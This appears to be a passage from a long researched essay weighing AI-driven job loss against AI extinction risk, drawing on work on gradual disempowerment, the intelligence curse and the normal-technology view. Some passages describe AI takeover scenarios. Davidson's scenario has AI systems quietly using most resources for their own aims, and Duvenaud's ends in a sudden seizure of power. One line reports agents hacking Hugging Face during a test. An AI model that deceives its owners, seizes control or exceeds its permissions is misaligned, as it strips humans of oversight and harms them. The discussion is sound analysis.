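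Karnofsky's weakest step is to set aside temporary unemployment as no different from the usual turnover of jobs. For Amodei's unemployment forecast to come true, AI would only have to take over office work faster than people can retrain or move, not beat everyone at everything. That could happen well before AI became dangerous. Karnofsky's argument is therefore much stronger against the idea that *permanent* joblessness is the near-term problem than against the idea that we face a severe shock to employment.

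The faster AI progresses, the sooner something worse might follow such a shock. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave years in which AI could disrupt work without replacing everyone. Kokotajlo's timeline might leave almost no such period.

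### Who already has a reason to act

The critics in the crowding-out debate say that extinction gets too much attention. People who put extinction first reply that concern about job loss has much stronger backing. Ministries, unions and economists already work on employment, and voters care about it too. Workers know when they have lost their jobs, and politicians who ignore them tend to lose elections.

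Extinction has no victims who can demand action before it is too late. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes the risk as a market failure, because people who pay to reduce it see no benefit for themselves. If a company spends a year making its AI safer, it bears the whole cost, while the reduction in risk is shared with 8 billion people who pay nothing. Politicians also have little incentive to act if the danger might arrive after they leave office. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only 1–3% of publications on AI are about safety.

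That percentage alone doesn't show that there is too little safety research, since most publications on aircraft aren't about crashes either. The focus on extinction is also gaining supporters. Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *AISN #86* (2026) that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed a statement criticising the risks Anthropic is taking. But a petition provides much less support than a ministry with a budget would.

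### How far to trust the probabilities

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to putting numbers on the risk because nobody has observed AI cause an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires. Gold thinks that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says "10%", most people wrongly assume it is an expert estimate. Hinton more or less agrees. According to dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years and added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings".

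The usual reply is that governments have to judge risks they have never seen happen. There has been no nuclear war between great powers, but countries still spend money to prevent one, and refusing to estimate the risk wouldn't make it zero. The case for putting extinction first also doesn't need an exact figure. In the first row of the earlier comparison, extinction is the larger expected loss if its chance is above about 0.3%, which would still be true if Hubinger's estimate were ten times too high.

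This reply works well against a claim that 10% should be 5%, but less well against deeper doubt. The forecasters' 0.38% is barely above the break-even point, and would be below it if unemployment lasted a lifetime. People who work on extinction risk are also more likely than others to have believed in it before they started, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. The survey of AI researchers is less affected by this problem, but knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting what it will do to civilisation.

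### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Multiplying chances by losses is a poor guide to action because it can absurdly rank the least believable threat first just for being the largest. Suppose 10 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. A one-in-a-million increase in the risk of extinction would then mean 10 million fewer expected lives, and almost any far-fetched story about the end of the world would take priority over any disease or recession.

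One reply is that a 5 or 10% chance isn't tiny. If people knew that an aeroplane had a 5% chance of crashing, they would not accuse a nervous passenger of obsessing over remote possibilities. Another is that the case doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* says that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might justify concern about the largest risks from AI, without assuming that the far future should dominate people's decisions. Jones's model supports this, but if the risk is 0.1% and his other assumptions stay the same, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero.

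In a passage quoted by Future Matters, the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that reducing extinction risk is often highly cost-effective, even if we place only a low value on each possible future life, "as long as we have some understanding of what will reduce that risk". This condition rules out most far-fetched scenarios, since nobody knows what would make them less likely. Whether it also rules out AI depends on whether anyone knows how to make AI safer.

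### Whether effort can move between the problems

Ranking the two problems is useful only to someone who could work on either, such as a donor, a legislator or a student choosing a career. It doesn't justify taking everyone off the smaller problem. It would be foolish, for example, for a labour ministry to stop paying benefits because extinction would be worse.

The extra people also need something useful to do. Forlini complained that Coxon gave a warning without proposing a law or naming a project that anyone could shut down. Christiano has since proposed that AI companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least months, possibly six to 12. He argues that a company can't safely slow down later if a rival could steal its methods and race ahead. He admits that few people share this view. He also told Patel that no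 single current approach to controlling superintelligence has better than even odds of working, so money alone may not improve safety much.

A pause like this would take nothing away from the unemployed, and it would probably delay some job losses, because companies couldn't replace workers with systems that didn't exist yet. Some people who fear extinction therefore see no need to choose between working on extinction and working on unemployment. Katja Grace, for example, calls the two "basically the same issue" in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*.

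## The case that unemployment and extinction are one problem

Grace argues that job loss and extinction, which seem to have little in common, could both happen because people lose power to machines that are better at everything. Several other writers have reached similar conclusions through different arguments. In most of their scenarios, no AI system has to attack anyone. People would notice unemployment first, but they could lose influence over the economy, then over governments, and eventually over whether they have enough to eat.

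### Why institutions look after people

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of a longer paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, starts from the reasons companies and governments serve people today. The obvious ones are that customers can shop elsewhere and voters can remove a government. Others are easy to miss because nobody designed them. A company needs workers, a treasury needs taxpayers and an army needs soldiers who will follow orders, so an institution that treats these people badly enough harms itself.

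David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, said on the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He said Western states have treated people well for the past 200 or 300 years because they needed free, property-owning citizens to make their countries richer and stronger.

AI could remove that need even if everyone involved would rather keep people in charge. Once machines perform surgery more safely than humans, for example, a hospital that lets a person operate risks its patients' lives. Duvenaud compares this to taking a child to work and letting them do the surgery. A company that keeps slower human managers loses customers to one that replaces them, and a country that keeps human generals may fear losing a war.

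Institutions could then gradually stop serving human interests without becoming hostile. If a government gets most of its revenue from AI companies, spending on schools no longer pays for itself by raising future tax revenue. The government might keep the schools open out of habit or decency, but it would have one less reason to improve them, and cutting their funding would become slightly easier with each budget.

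Changes in the economy, the state and culture could reinforce one another. As wages fall and AI companies' profits rise, the companies could spend more on lobbying for looser rules, which would let them replace more workers. AI systems would also produce more of what people read and watch, including arguments that these changes are progress.

Kulveit and colleagues' least familiar argument is that AI could remove a limit on how bad a culture can be for its members. In the past, a culture that was bad enough tended to disappear. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex and died out, though a crusade against them was a large part of the reason. If machines did the work and the fighting, a culture could be terrible for people without weakening the society that held it.

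In the last step, people who have lost influence also lose the means of survival. People need land, energy and working supply chains, and so do data centres and robot factories. If machines mostly produced things for other machines, the economy might stop maintaining the farms and ports that people depend on, and people with no money and little political power couldn't make that maintenance resume. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a shorter version of this path, in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford basic needs. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which robots become legal persons in 2030, then outnumber humans as consumers and later as voters.

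All this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual systems would not be enough, and they admit that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing the wider process.

People often respond that if one institution fails, another will step in. Jan Kulveit's *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* compares this response to a shell game, the street trick in which a pea is always under some other cup. The table shows the pattern.

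| | Why it serves people now | What AI could change | Who is supposed to step in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | Companies need workers and customers | Machines do the work and much of the buying | The state, by regulating companies and taxing owners |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | AI companies pay the taxes and machines do the jobs | Culture, through public opinion and voters |
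| Culture | People create it and pay for it | AI creates most of it | The economy, because people with money choose what to buy |

Each reassurance is reasonable on its own, but the institutions in the last column are all simultaneously losing their own reasons to serve people, and each has to do more as the others weaken.

### Why the unemployed might lose more than their jobs

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace argues that people get what they want from the world by earning wages, but also by investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. If AI shut them out of wages alone, the result would be a terrible upheaval, but probably not extinction. Unemployment is the easiest loss to see, but she finds it implausible that it would be the only one, because a machine that can outperform people at every paid job should also be better at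 picking investments and winning arguments.

Her argument depends on more assumptions than the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. She assumes that people will turn AI systems into agents that act independently, and that those agents will have the wrong goals. The agents might then defeat humanity in one blow or, as she puts it, in "a trillion small familiar ways".

Skill is only one source of power, though. A billionaire's heir with no talent for business still owns the shares, and a voter who knows nothing about tax policy has as many votes as a professor of economics. Grace allows for this when she says people could keep power if whoever held it chose to grant it to them. So her argument depends heavily on whether laws that give people votes and property would survive once people could no longer defend them.

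Jess Whittlestone, who writes as jesswhittles, is more tentative. She thinks job displacement could become an extreme risk if AI can do most cognitive work better than people, companies automate most valuable work, and people fail to keep high-level control of the systems doing it. She calls these assumptions debatable but not unreasonable.

She thinks the link between the two subjects is neglected. Plenty of people discuss AI and jobs, but mostly as a question of who gets paid. People who worry about extreme risks tend to see employment as someone else's field, so few of them ask how to stop job displacement from leading to a loss of human control. That gap has probably narrowed since she wrote in 2025, because lists of possible AI catastrophes now include job displacement as a route to losing control, though listing the risk is far from having a policy to address it.

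### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) base their argument on countries that already earn money without needing most of their citizens. Economists call it a "resource curse" when countries rich in oil or minerals grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. One explanation is that a government funded by oil has little to gain from educating people it doesn't need to tax. The "intelligence curse" would be the same problem with AI in place of oil.

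Drago and Laine expect the "intelligence curse" to be worse than the resource curse. An oil state still needs some people to drill and to guard the wells, and its rulers know the oil may run out. AI could replace the drillers and the guards, and it would keep improving.

They also answer proposals like Jack Clark's for many more teachers and nurses. Parents without incomes can't pay for human teachers, though they may well still want them, and a state that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to pay.

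Actual oil states have a much more mixed record than the name "curse" suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and autocrats had long ruled both. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, overlooks this variety. It describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

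The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote for this comparison, think rulers share resource wealth when they believe their survival depends on it. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the province of Dhofar when he took power in 1970, which gave him a strong reason to win people over. So rulers may look after people they don't need if they fear them. AI could weaken this protection too, because a government with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear from a revolt.

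Norway escaped the curse in another way, by having a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil and by putting the proceeds into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But only about 30% of the state's revenue comes from oil, so the state still depends heavily on people who work. Norway is good evidence that strong institutions can handle a windfall, but we can't tell from it what those institutions would do if citizens' work brought in no revenue.

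The comparison with oil therefore supports a weaker claim than the word "curse" implies. A state that stops needing its people can treat them well or badly, depending on who can hold it to account when the money arrives.

### Whether being outcompeted means losing everything

An essay discussed on an AI safety forum argued that existential risk comes from people ceasing to be useful. On this view, if people stayed competitive at most tasks, an AI would rather trade with them, or even enslave them, than kill them.

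A commenter replied that being worse than AI at everything needn't cause unemployment, because comparative advantage leaves room for trade. Even people whose wages fell too low to live on could survive if they owned land, since they could use cheap machines to grow food on it. The commenter thought the real danger was that powerful AI systems would take what people own instead of buying it, and that calling this "unemployment" would be like using the word for wars and violent revolutions.

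This is a good objection to treating joblessness as the *cause* of extinction. But it offers limited comfort to people who lose their jobs, since the poorer half of the world's adults own only about 1% of its wealth. Most of them have no field for a robot to work. Even if AI respected every property right, they would depend on charity or public support. That would be a catastrophe for billions of people, but not extinction, since the owners would survive.

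The objection also depends heavily on property law. Police facing AI-assisted criminals will probably rely on AI themselves, so landowners would need the AI systems enforcing their claims to be trustworthy. The commenter recognised this, and expected superhuman AI not to respect property at all.

Retired people are a more familiar example of how people can be unnecessary to the economy without being powerless. No employer needs them, yet in many democracies they are among the best-protected groups, because they vote and the law guarantees their pensions. Landlords and shareholders also live comfortably without working.

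But pensioners live among people who work. Their children and neighbours pay the taxes and staff the courts, and most workers expect to retire one day, so they have a personal interest in protecting pensions. Pensioners are also more exposed than workers if that protection fails, since a worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage. The example of pensioners shows that law can protect people whose work isn't needed while other people's work still is, but it doesn't show whether that protection would last if no one's work were needed.

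### Whether a few people would keep control

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, accepts much of this but disputes who would lose. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he points out that if AI earns no wages, the income it produces goes to its human owners. If AI systems did earn wages, people could make more copies until competition drove wages down to the cost of running the machines. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50%.

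So Davidson expects extreme inequality, in which only a small group of owners, executives and officials keeps control. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose power too if their AI systems were truthful and did what they wanted, since there would be few enough of these leaders to make a deal. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

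Defenders of the original argument answer that people can lose control of what they formally own. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't set the rates or decide how the money is spent. The shareholders of an AI-run company might be in a similar position. But the history of the monarchy partly supports Davidson, because English kings lost some of their power in open conflict. Parliament fought a civil war against one king and executed him, and another lost his throne in 1688. People who hold power usually resist losing it, so a struggle that somebody wins seems more likely than everyone quietly losing power at once.

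Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and the most profitable systems give their owners a little of what they want while using more than 99% of their resources for worthless aims of their own. Because people like ideas that make sense of what they are already doing, they come to believe this arrangement is fine and avoid AI systems that would tell them otherwise. He found the story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely on this scale.

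If alignment is solved, his objection removes much of the reason to expect *gradual* extinction. But it offers little reassurance to people outside the small group. In Davidson's world, they would be a permanent underclass without political power, and whether they lived well would depend on the owners' generosity. Whether that counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on the definition, because some of humanity would still control the future.

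### Whether people would let it happen

Many scenarios of slow decline include very little opposition. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines the one by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that every feedback loop in them makes matters worse. But real societies argue, organise and sometimes revolt. As more people lose work, for instance, more might vote for candidates who promise to restrict AI, which would slow further job losses.

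Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that brings it down, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to make people powerless could set off a conflict long before AI does so. He calls such a conflict a "social singularity". The reaction to Coxon's resignation in September 2026, when most people still had jobs, gives his argument some support.

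This makes a smooth slide into irrelevance less believable, but resistance can fail, and conflict has its own dangers. Some forms of resistance, such as a general strike, also stop working once the economy no longer needs workers.

Davidson also argues that gradual disempowerment can wait, because people will understand it much better as it unfolds and will have powerful AI to help them respond, while a sudden takeover might leave no second chance. He is probably right that people will understand the problem better later. But if they lose bargaining power at each stage, they may by then be less able to do anything about it.

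### How far the two problems overlap

Grace concedes that either outcome can happen alone. If people built AI that cared about them in the right way, it could do all the work and leave them safe. An extremely capable AI might also kill everyone while most people still had jobs, which is roughly in line with Karnofsky's and Christiano's arguments. So unemployment and extinction are the same problem only in scenarios where people slowly lose power to AI systems whose goals differ from theirs.

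Duvenaud described a looser connection between job loss and extinction that may be more realistic. He puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70–80%, but he doesn't expect all of that loss to be gradual. He told 80,000 Hours that the most likely course is a period of slow disempowerment, perhaps until machines run much of the military, followed by a coup or some other sudden seizure of power. On this account, job loss weakens people's hold on the state rather than turning into extinction itself, and a later attempt to take control then meets less resistance.

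People could also lose influence without any rise in unemployment, and a government that watched only the unemployment rate would miss the loss. *The Division of Understanding* (2026) models an economy in which every worker displaced by AI finds another job. Voters learn some of what they know about public affairs from their work, so moving them into different jobs changes what the electorate understands. Companies use AI wherever it saves the most labour and ignore this side effect, even when automating something else would produce just as much and leave voters better informed.

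### Protecting influence as well as income

Cash payments are an obvious remedy if the main danger is poverty, but they do much less about a loss of power, because people who live on a payment depend on whoever sets it. Duvenaud expects that many of these people would become something like full-time activists, since persuading the government to give their group more would be the only way to get ahead. Politics would become more unstable, and governments would be tempted to shut citizens out of it.

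Whittlestone suggests asking which jobs, such as some in politics, the economy and infrastructure, people should keep so that humanity controls its future. The resulting list is very different from one meant to protect livelihoods. There are far more call-centre workers than judges or army officers, but replacing all the judges and officers with AI would weaken people's control over the state more. Whittlestone also thinks societies may need arrangements in which power depends less on work, though she doesn't claim to know what they would look like.

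Davidson proposes giving everyone a sum of money from taxes on AI, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. People would then own a source of income that the government didn't have to renew in each budget. Norway's fund, at $300,000 per person, would provide each person with $9,000 a year at a 3% return, which is useful but not enough to live on in Norway. A later government could still abolish the scheme, but it would have to take away property people already owned, which is usually harder than freezing a benefit.

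Drago and Laine focus more on the technology itself. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more useful, and later AI that answers directly to individual users. They also want better defences against AI-enabled disasters, partly because fear of such disasters gives governments a reason to centralise control. Duvenaud doubts that governments would allow AI to be fully loyal to individual users, since it could organise very effective protests against the government.

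*Position* proposes a tax on AI use and argues that governments should pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. That makes sense, but if the tax became a state's main source of revenue, the state would depend on AI companies much as an oil state depends on its wells. Paying the money straight into accounts that citizens own, as in Davidson's scheme, would reduce that dependence.

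These proposals may interest more people than the usual focus on benefits suggests. According to *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, citizens have views on the pace, direction and terms of technological change as well as on how to compensate people for their losses.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output to find out whether people are losing influence, and Whittlestone endorses the idea. But it is hard to decide which output to count as AI's. If an AI system manages a pension fund and nobody checks its choices, national accounts still record the returns as income for the pensioners. AI's share would be zero if measured by who owns the fund, but close to 100% if measured by who makes the decisions, which is the measure that matters for control.

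Existing statistics mostly don't measure whether people could still overrule machines or do without them. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) brings together figures on AI investment, adoption by companies, robots, energy use and shifts in employment, which can show how much work is moving to machines. Regulators could get closer to measuring human control by recording how often officials reject an AI system's recommendation on a loan or a benefit claim, and whether the office could still function without the system.

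Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. They think the intelligence curse will be taking hold when the budgets of OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, begin to look like those of resource states. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member country. But countries that depend on resources to a similar degree can fare very differently. Resources provide about 30% of state revenue in Norway and about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where nearly three-quarters of people live on less than $2.15 a day. War and misrule account for much of that difference, so the revenue figure would need to be read alongside evidence of whether citizens can still remove the people who spend the money.

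## The case that both fears are overstated

Forecasts of mass unemployment and of lost control often assume that once AI can do something, it will soon be doing it everywhere. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known case against this assumption. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. They expect AI to bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so they don't consider themselves AI sceptics. But they doubt that the change will be sudden, or that people will need drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs to stay in control of AI.

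### Why inventions spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as coding agents. Individuals then learn to use the products, and finally organisations, training and laws adapt. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in software.

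He used factories as an example in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, published in the pair's newsletter. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came from putting power wherever it was useful and rearranging the floor around an assembly line. These changes also required training and hiring workers differently, and they took about 40 years.

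AI companies can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, which makes adoption look faster than it is. A companion guide to AI as Normal Technology points out that people with access to a tool may not use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

Unreliability also slows adoption. An AI agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always handle the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can give it those tasks and leave the rest to people. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on every task, in which case someone has to check all its work. Narayanan says the standard tests give both agents the same score. When his team measured accuracy and reliability separately, they found that over about two years accuracy had risen sharply but reliability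 had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

Narayanan and Kapoor say a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because the slow stages come after the invention. This is consistent, but it means that only a rapid reorganisation of work, not a test score or mathematical proof, could show that they are wrong about the economy.

### What software engineers do besides write code

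In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) examine the occupation where AI is furthest along. They divide the job into three layers: deciding what to build, writing the software, and delivering it, which includes testing it and taking responsibility if it fails. AI has taken over much of the middle layer. A study of 100,000 developers found that AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases.

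Narayanan estimates that the middle layer was about a third of the work before AI. Suppose a project takes 90 hours, 30 for each layer. If AI makes the writing instant, the project still takes 60 hours, so each engineer can finish 50% more projects. A company that wants the same amount of software as before needs a third fewer engineers, but one that wants 50% more needs just as many.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for software to keep growing, because people have always found uses for more of it when it got cheaper. By contrast, most farm jobs disappeared when machines made farmers more productive, because people can eat only so much.

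The argument depends heavily on how much of the job AI can do. In older studies, developers spent anywhere from 9% to 61% of their time coding. If the share were 61% and AI made coding instant, each engineer could finish more than two and a half times as many projects, and demand would have to grow as much to keep them all employed. AI might also get better at deciding and testing. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people would then move on to harder decisions, and that someone must still be accountable. But accountability is partly a choice, and a company under pressure to cut costs could choose to check less.

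### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at layoffs that executives or reporters had attributed to AI, and found another explanation each time. Block, a payments company, credited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was short of money. Snap cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% said they had made large cuts in anticipation of what AI would do, while only 2% said they had done so because of AI they were using.

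Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers to tick a box on mass-layoff notices if AI was a cause. By late May 2026 one company, Nespresso, had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But employers may have reasons not to tick the box, and the notices don't count people who were never hired. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI affects jobs mostly by slowing hiring, and they cite a Federal Reserve estimate that it has slowed the growth of software employment by about three percentage points a year. When a company lays off workers because it expects AI to replace them, they lose their jobs even if the company is wrong.

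Some critics blame journalists for repeating the companies' explanations. In *The Dangers of “Vibe Reporting” About AI*, Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, compares two articles about Amazon's decision to lay off 16,000 people. Quartz surrounded the news with quotations about AI's disruptive potential but didn't claim that AI had replaced anyone. CNBC explained that Amazon was removing layers of management it had added during the pandemic, in a series of cuts that began in 2022. Newport calls Quartz's approach "vibe reporting" because it leaves readers with an impression that the facts don't support.

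Conor Smyth, an economics student who writes for the media watchdog FAIR, makes a similar complaint about stories that AI is taking graduates' jobs. According to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Unpacking the Narrative of AI Job Loss*, Smyth thinks these stories distract from the Trump administration's effect on entry-level hiring. Critics of extinction talk likewise say it draws attention away from jobs. Neither Newport nor Smyth rules out serious effects later. Newport's example shows how an article can mislead, but two articles can't show how common such articles are.

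### Whether fear is a sales pitch

The columnist Parmy Olson thinks AI companies have encouraged both fears because fear sells. In *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, Olson (2026) recalls that Sam Altman spoke of existential risk in 2023. By April 2026, she writes, such talk had gone out of fashion and executives were presenting AI as a job killer instead.

A warning about job losses can also work as an advertisement. If AI can replace half of all junior staff, employers could save half their wages. It is harder to see how a warning about extinction would appeal to customers. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, compares the industry to a company selling a microwave that cooks perfectly but paralyses the family and might kill them. Extinction warnings might still attract investors, as Gary Marcus argues.

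The shift Olson describes is also less clear-cut than it sounds, because OpenAI was talking about jobs at the same time as its chief executive was talking about extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023) was already making the marketing argument in March 2023, and one of its examples was OpenAI's research estimating that about 19% of jobs would have at least half their tasks exposed to language models.

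In *The AI jobs crisis no one is talking about* (June 2026), Olson noted that Altman and Dario Amodei had softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. Olson suggested that they now had to reassure investors and pension funds as well as attract employers. This explanation may be right, but it is hard to test because it accounts for both raising the alarm and lowering it. It also fits poorly with Amodei's renewed warning about jobs that same month and with Altman's decision in September to postpone OpenAI's share sale.

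Some sceptics also have money at stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, reports a rebuttal of the underclass story by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. An interest in selling AI is as much a reason to discount the firm's reassurance as it is to discount Amodei's warnings, though either forecast could still be right.

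Olson expects neither mass unemployment nor a boom in productivity. She thinks many of the remaining jobs will get worse, as people check a machine's work instead of doing the work themselves. Subtitle translators, for example, now edit AI's translations. Because they still have jobs, unemployment figures wouldn't show that their work has gotten worse.

### Three views among labour experts

In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) sorts experts on AI and work into three camps. The camps disagree mainly about how fast employers will be able to use AI and how many new jobs it will create.

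| Camp | What happens to work | What has to be true | Some of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarmed | AI replaces much white-collar work within about a decade | AI improves quickly, employers adopt it and few new jobs appear | Experts rated GPT-5.4's work equal to or better than a professional's on 83% of tasks |
| Patient | AI reshapes jobs over several decades | AI stays unreliable and organisations change slowly | The best AI system completed about 4% of multi-day freelance projects to a human standard |
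| Excited | AI creates more jobs than it removes | Lower prices raise demand, and new businesses need people | Finnish firms that automated between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23% |

The first two results date from March 2026. The 83% comes from tasks that take a professional about seven hours, and the 4% from complete projects that take a freelancer several days. AI could evidently do many parts of a job well before it could do the whole job. The Finnish result is weaker evidence about the whole economy than it looks, because firms that automate may grow by taking business from firms that don't.

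Tawil argues that governments can act without knowing which camp is right. Even patient experts expect some occupations, such as customer service, to shrink considerably within 15 years. The three forecasts could also come true one after another, with slow adoption for years and then a breakthrough that removes the obstacles. He recommends better data, small trials of training programmes, and wage insurance, which covers part of the lost income when displaced workers take lower-paid jobs. These would cost little if the alarm turned out to be false.

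Tawil's proposals would also do little if the alarmed camp turned out to be right. Wage insurance helps only people who find another job, and that camp fears many won't. Tawil presents them as a foundation that governments could build on, and wants researchers to agree in advance on the figures that should trigger stronger measures.

### Capability and adoption in late 2026

Sceptics who expected AI to stall have predicted poorly. Tawil's patient camp thought AI would fail at many long, complex tasks for at least another decade. In his July keynote, Narayanan said language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which scientists connect unrelated ideas. Fortune (2026) reported that within two weeks AI had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on since 1939. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis followed in the autumn.

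Narayanan's narrower claim, that AI does best where someone can check the answer, has held up better, since a computer can check a proof line by line. The results in mathematics also offer some support for his view that people are slow to use what AI can already do. When OpenAI's Astra model solved ten major open problems, Zvi observed in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that other models could solve some of them too once people tried, so those models already had an ability that nobody had used.

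AI also writes most of the code at leading laboratories. Each Anthropic engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to a company securities filing reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026). The engineers increasingly direct and review the work, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

Most other workplaces are changing far more slowly:

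- About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60%.
- Gallup (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.
- McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had stopped rising.

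These surveys measure different things. The Census Bureau counts businesses, so a corner shop counts as much as a supermarket chain. Tawil complains that its yes-or-no question can't distinguish a firm that occasionally uses AI to draft an email from one that has reorganized its work around AI. Still, all three surveys support the claim that adoption lags well behind capability.

### Whether slow adoption means safety or delay

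If AI eliminates jobs slowly enough, people who already have those jobs could be almost as secure as if none were lost. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, 25 of whom retire each year, and AI eventually removes 300 of the jobs. If that takes 20 years, 15 jobs disappear each year, and retirements cover the loss without layoffs. If it takes three years, 100 jobs disappear each year, and employers have to lay off 75 people a year in addition to the 25 who retire.

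The slow version is much harder on newcomers. Employers who used to replace all 25 retiring workers would now hire only ten, so openings would be 60% lower for two decades. A gradual change can therefore cause few layoffs and still shut many young people out of the occupation.

Slow adoption by ordinary businesses offers much less protection against extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and that laws, liability and human supervision can limit what it does. But the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer had used them. An AI system that escaped from a laboratory could do harm even if businesses were slow to adopt AI.

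Narayanan and Kapoor say their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. Part of Narayanan's safety argument is that people should refuse to let AI own companies and hire and fire people, which he thinks would be a catastrophe for democracy even if the AI were well behaved. Writers on gradual disempowerment have a similar fear, but he is more hopeful that people can prevent this outcome through politics. He was still defending the normal-technology view in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

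Others who dismiss the extinction story still see dangers in it. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that talk of rogue synthetic minds misdirects public concern and derails regulation. Newport considers superintelligence a fairy tale but still wants governments to intervene, because he thinks companies run reckless experiments in pursuit of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. They doubt this would quickly transform the economy, because a new medicine, for example, would still need years of clinical trials. In August 2026 they argued that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. Anthropic estimated in a September post that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

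## What has happened to employment so far

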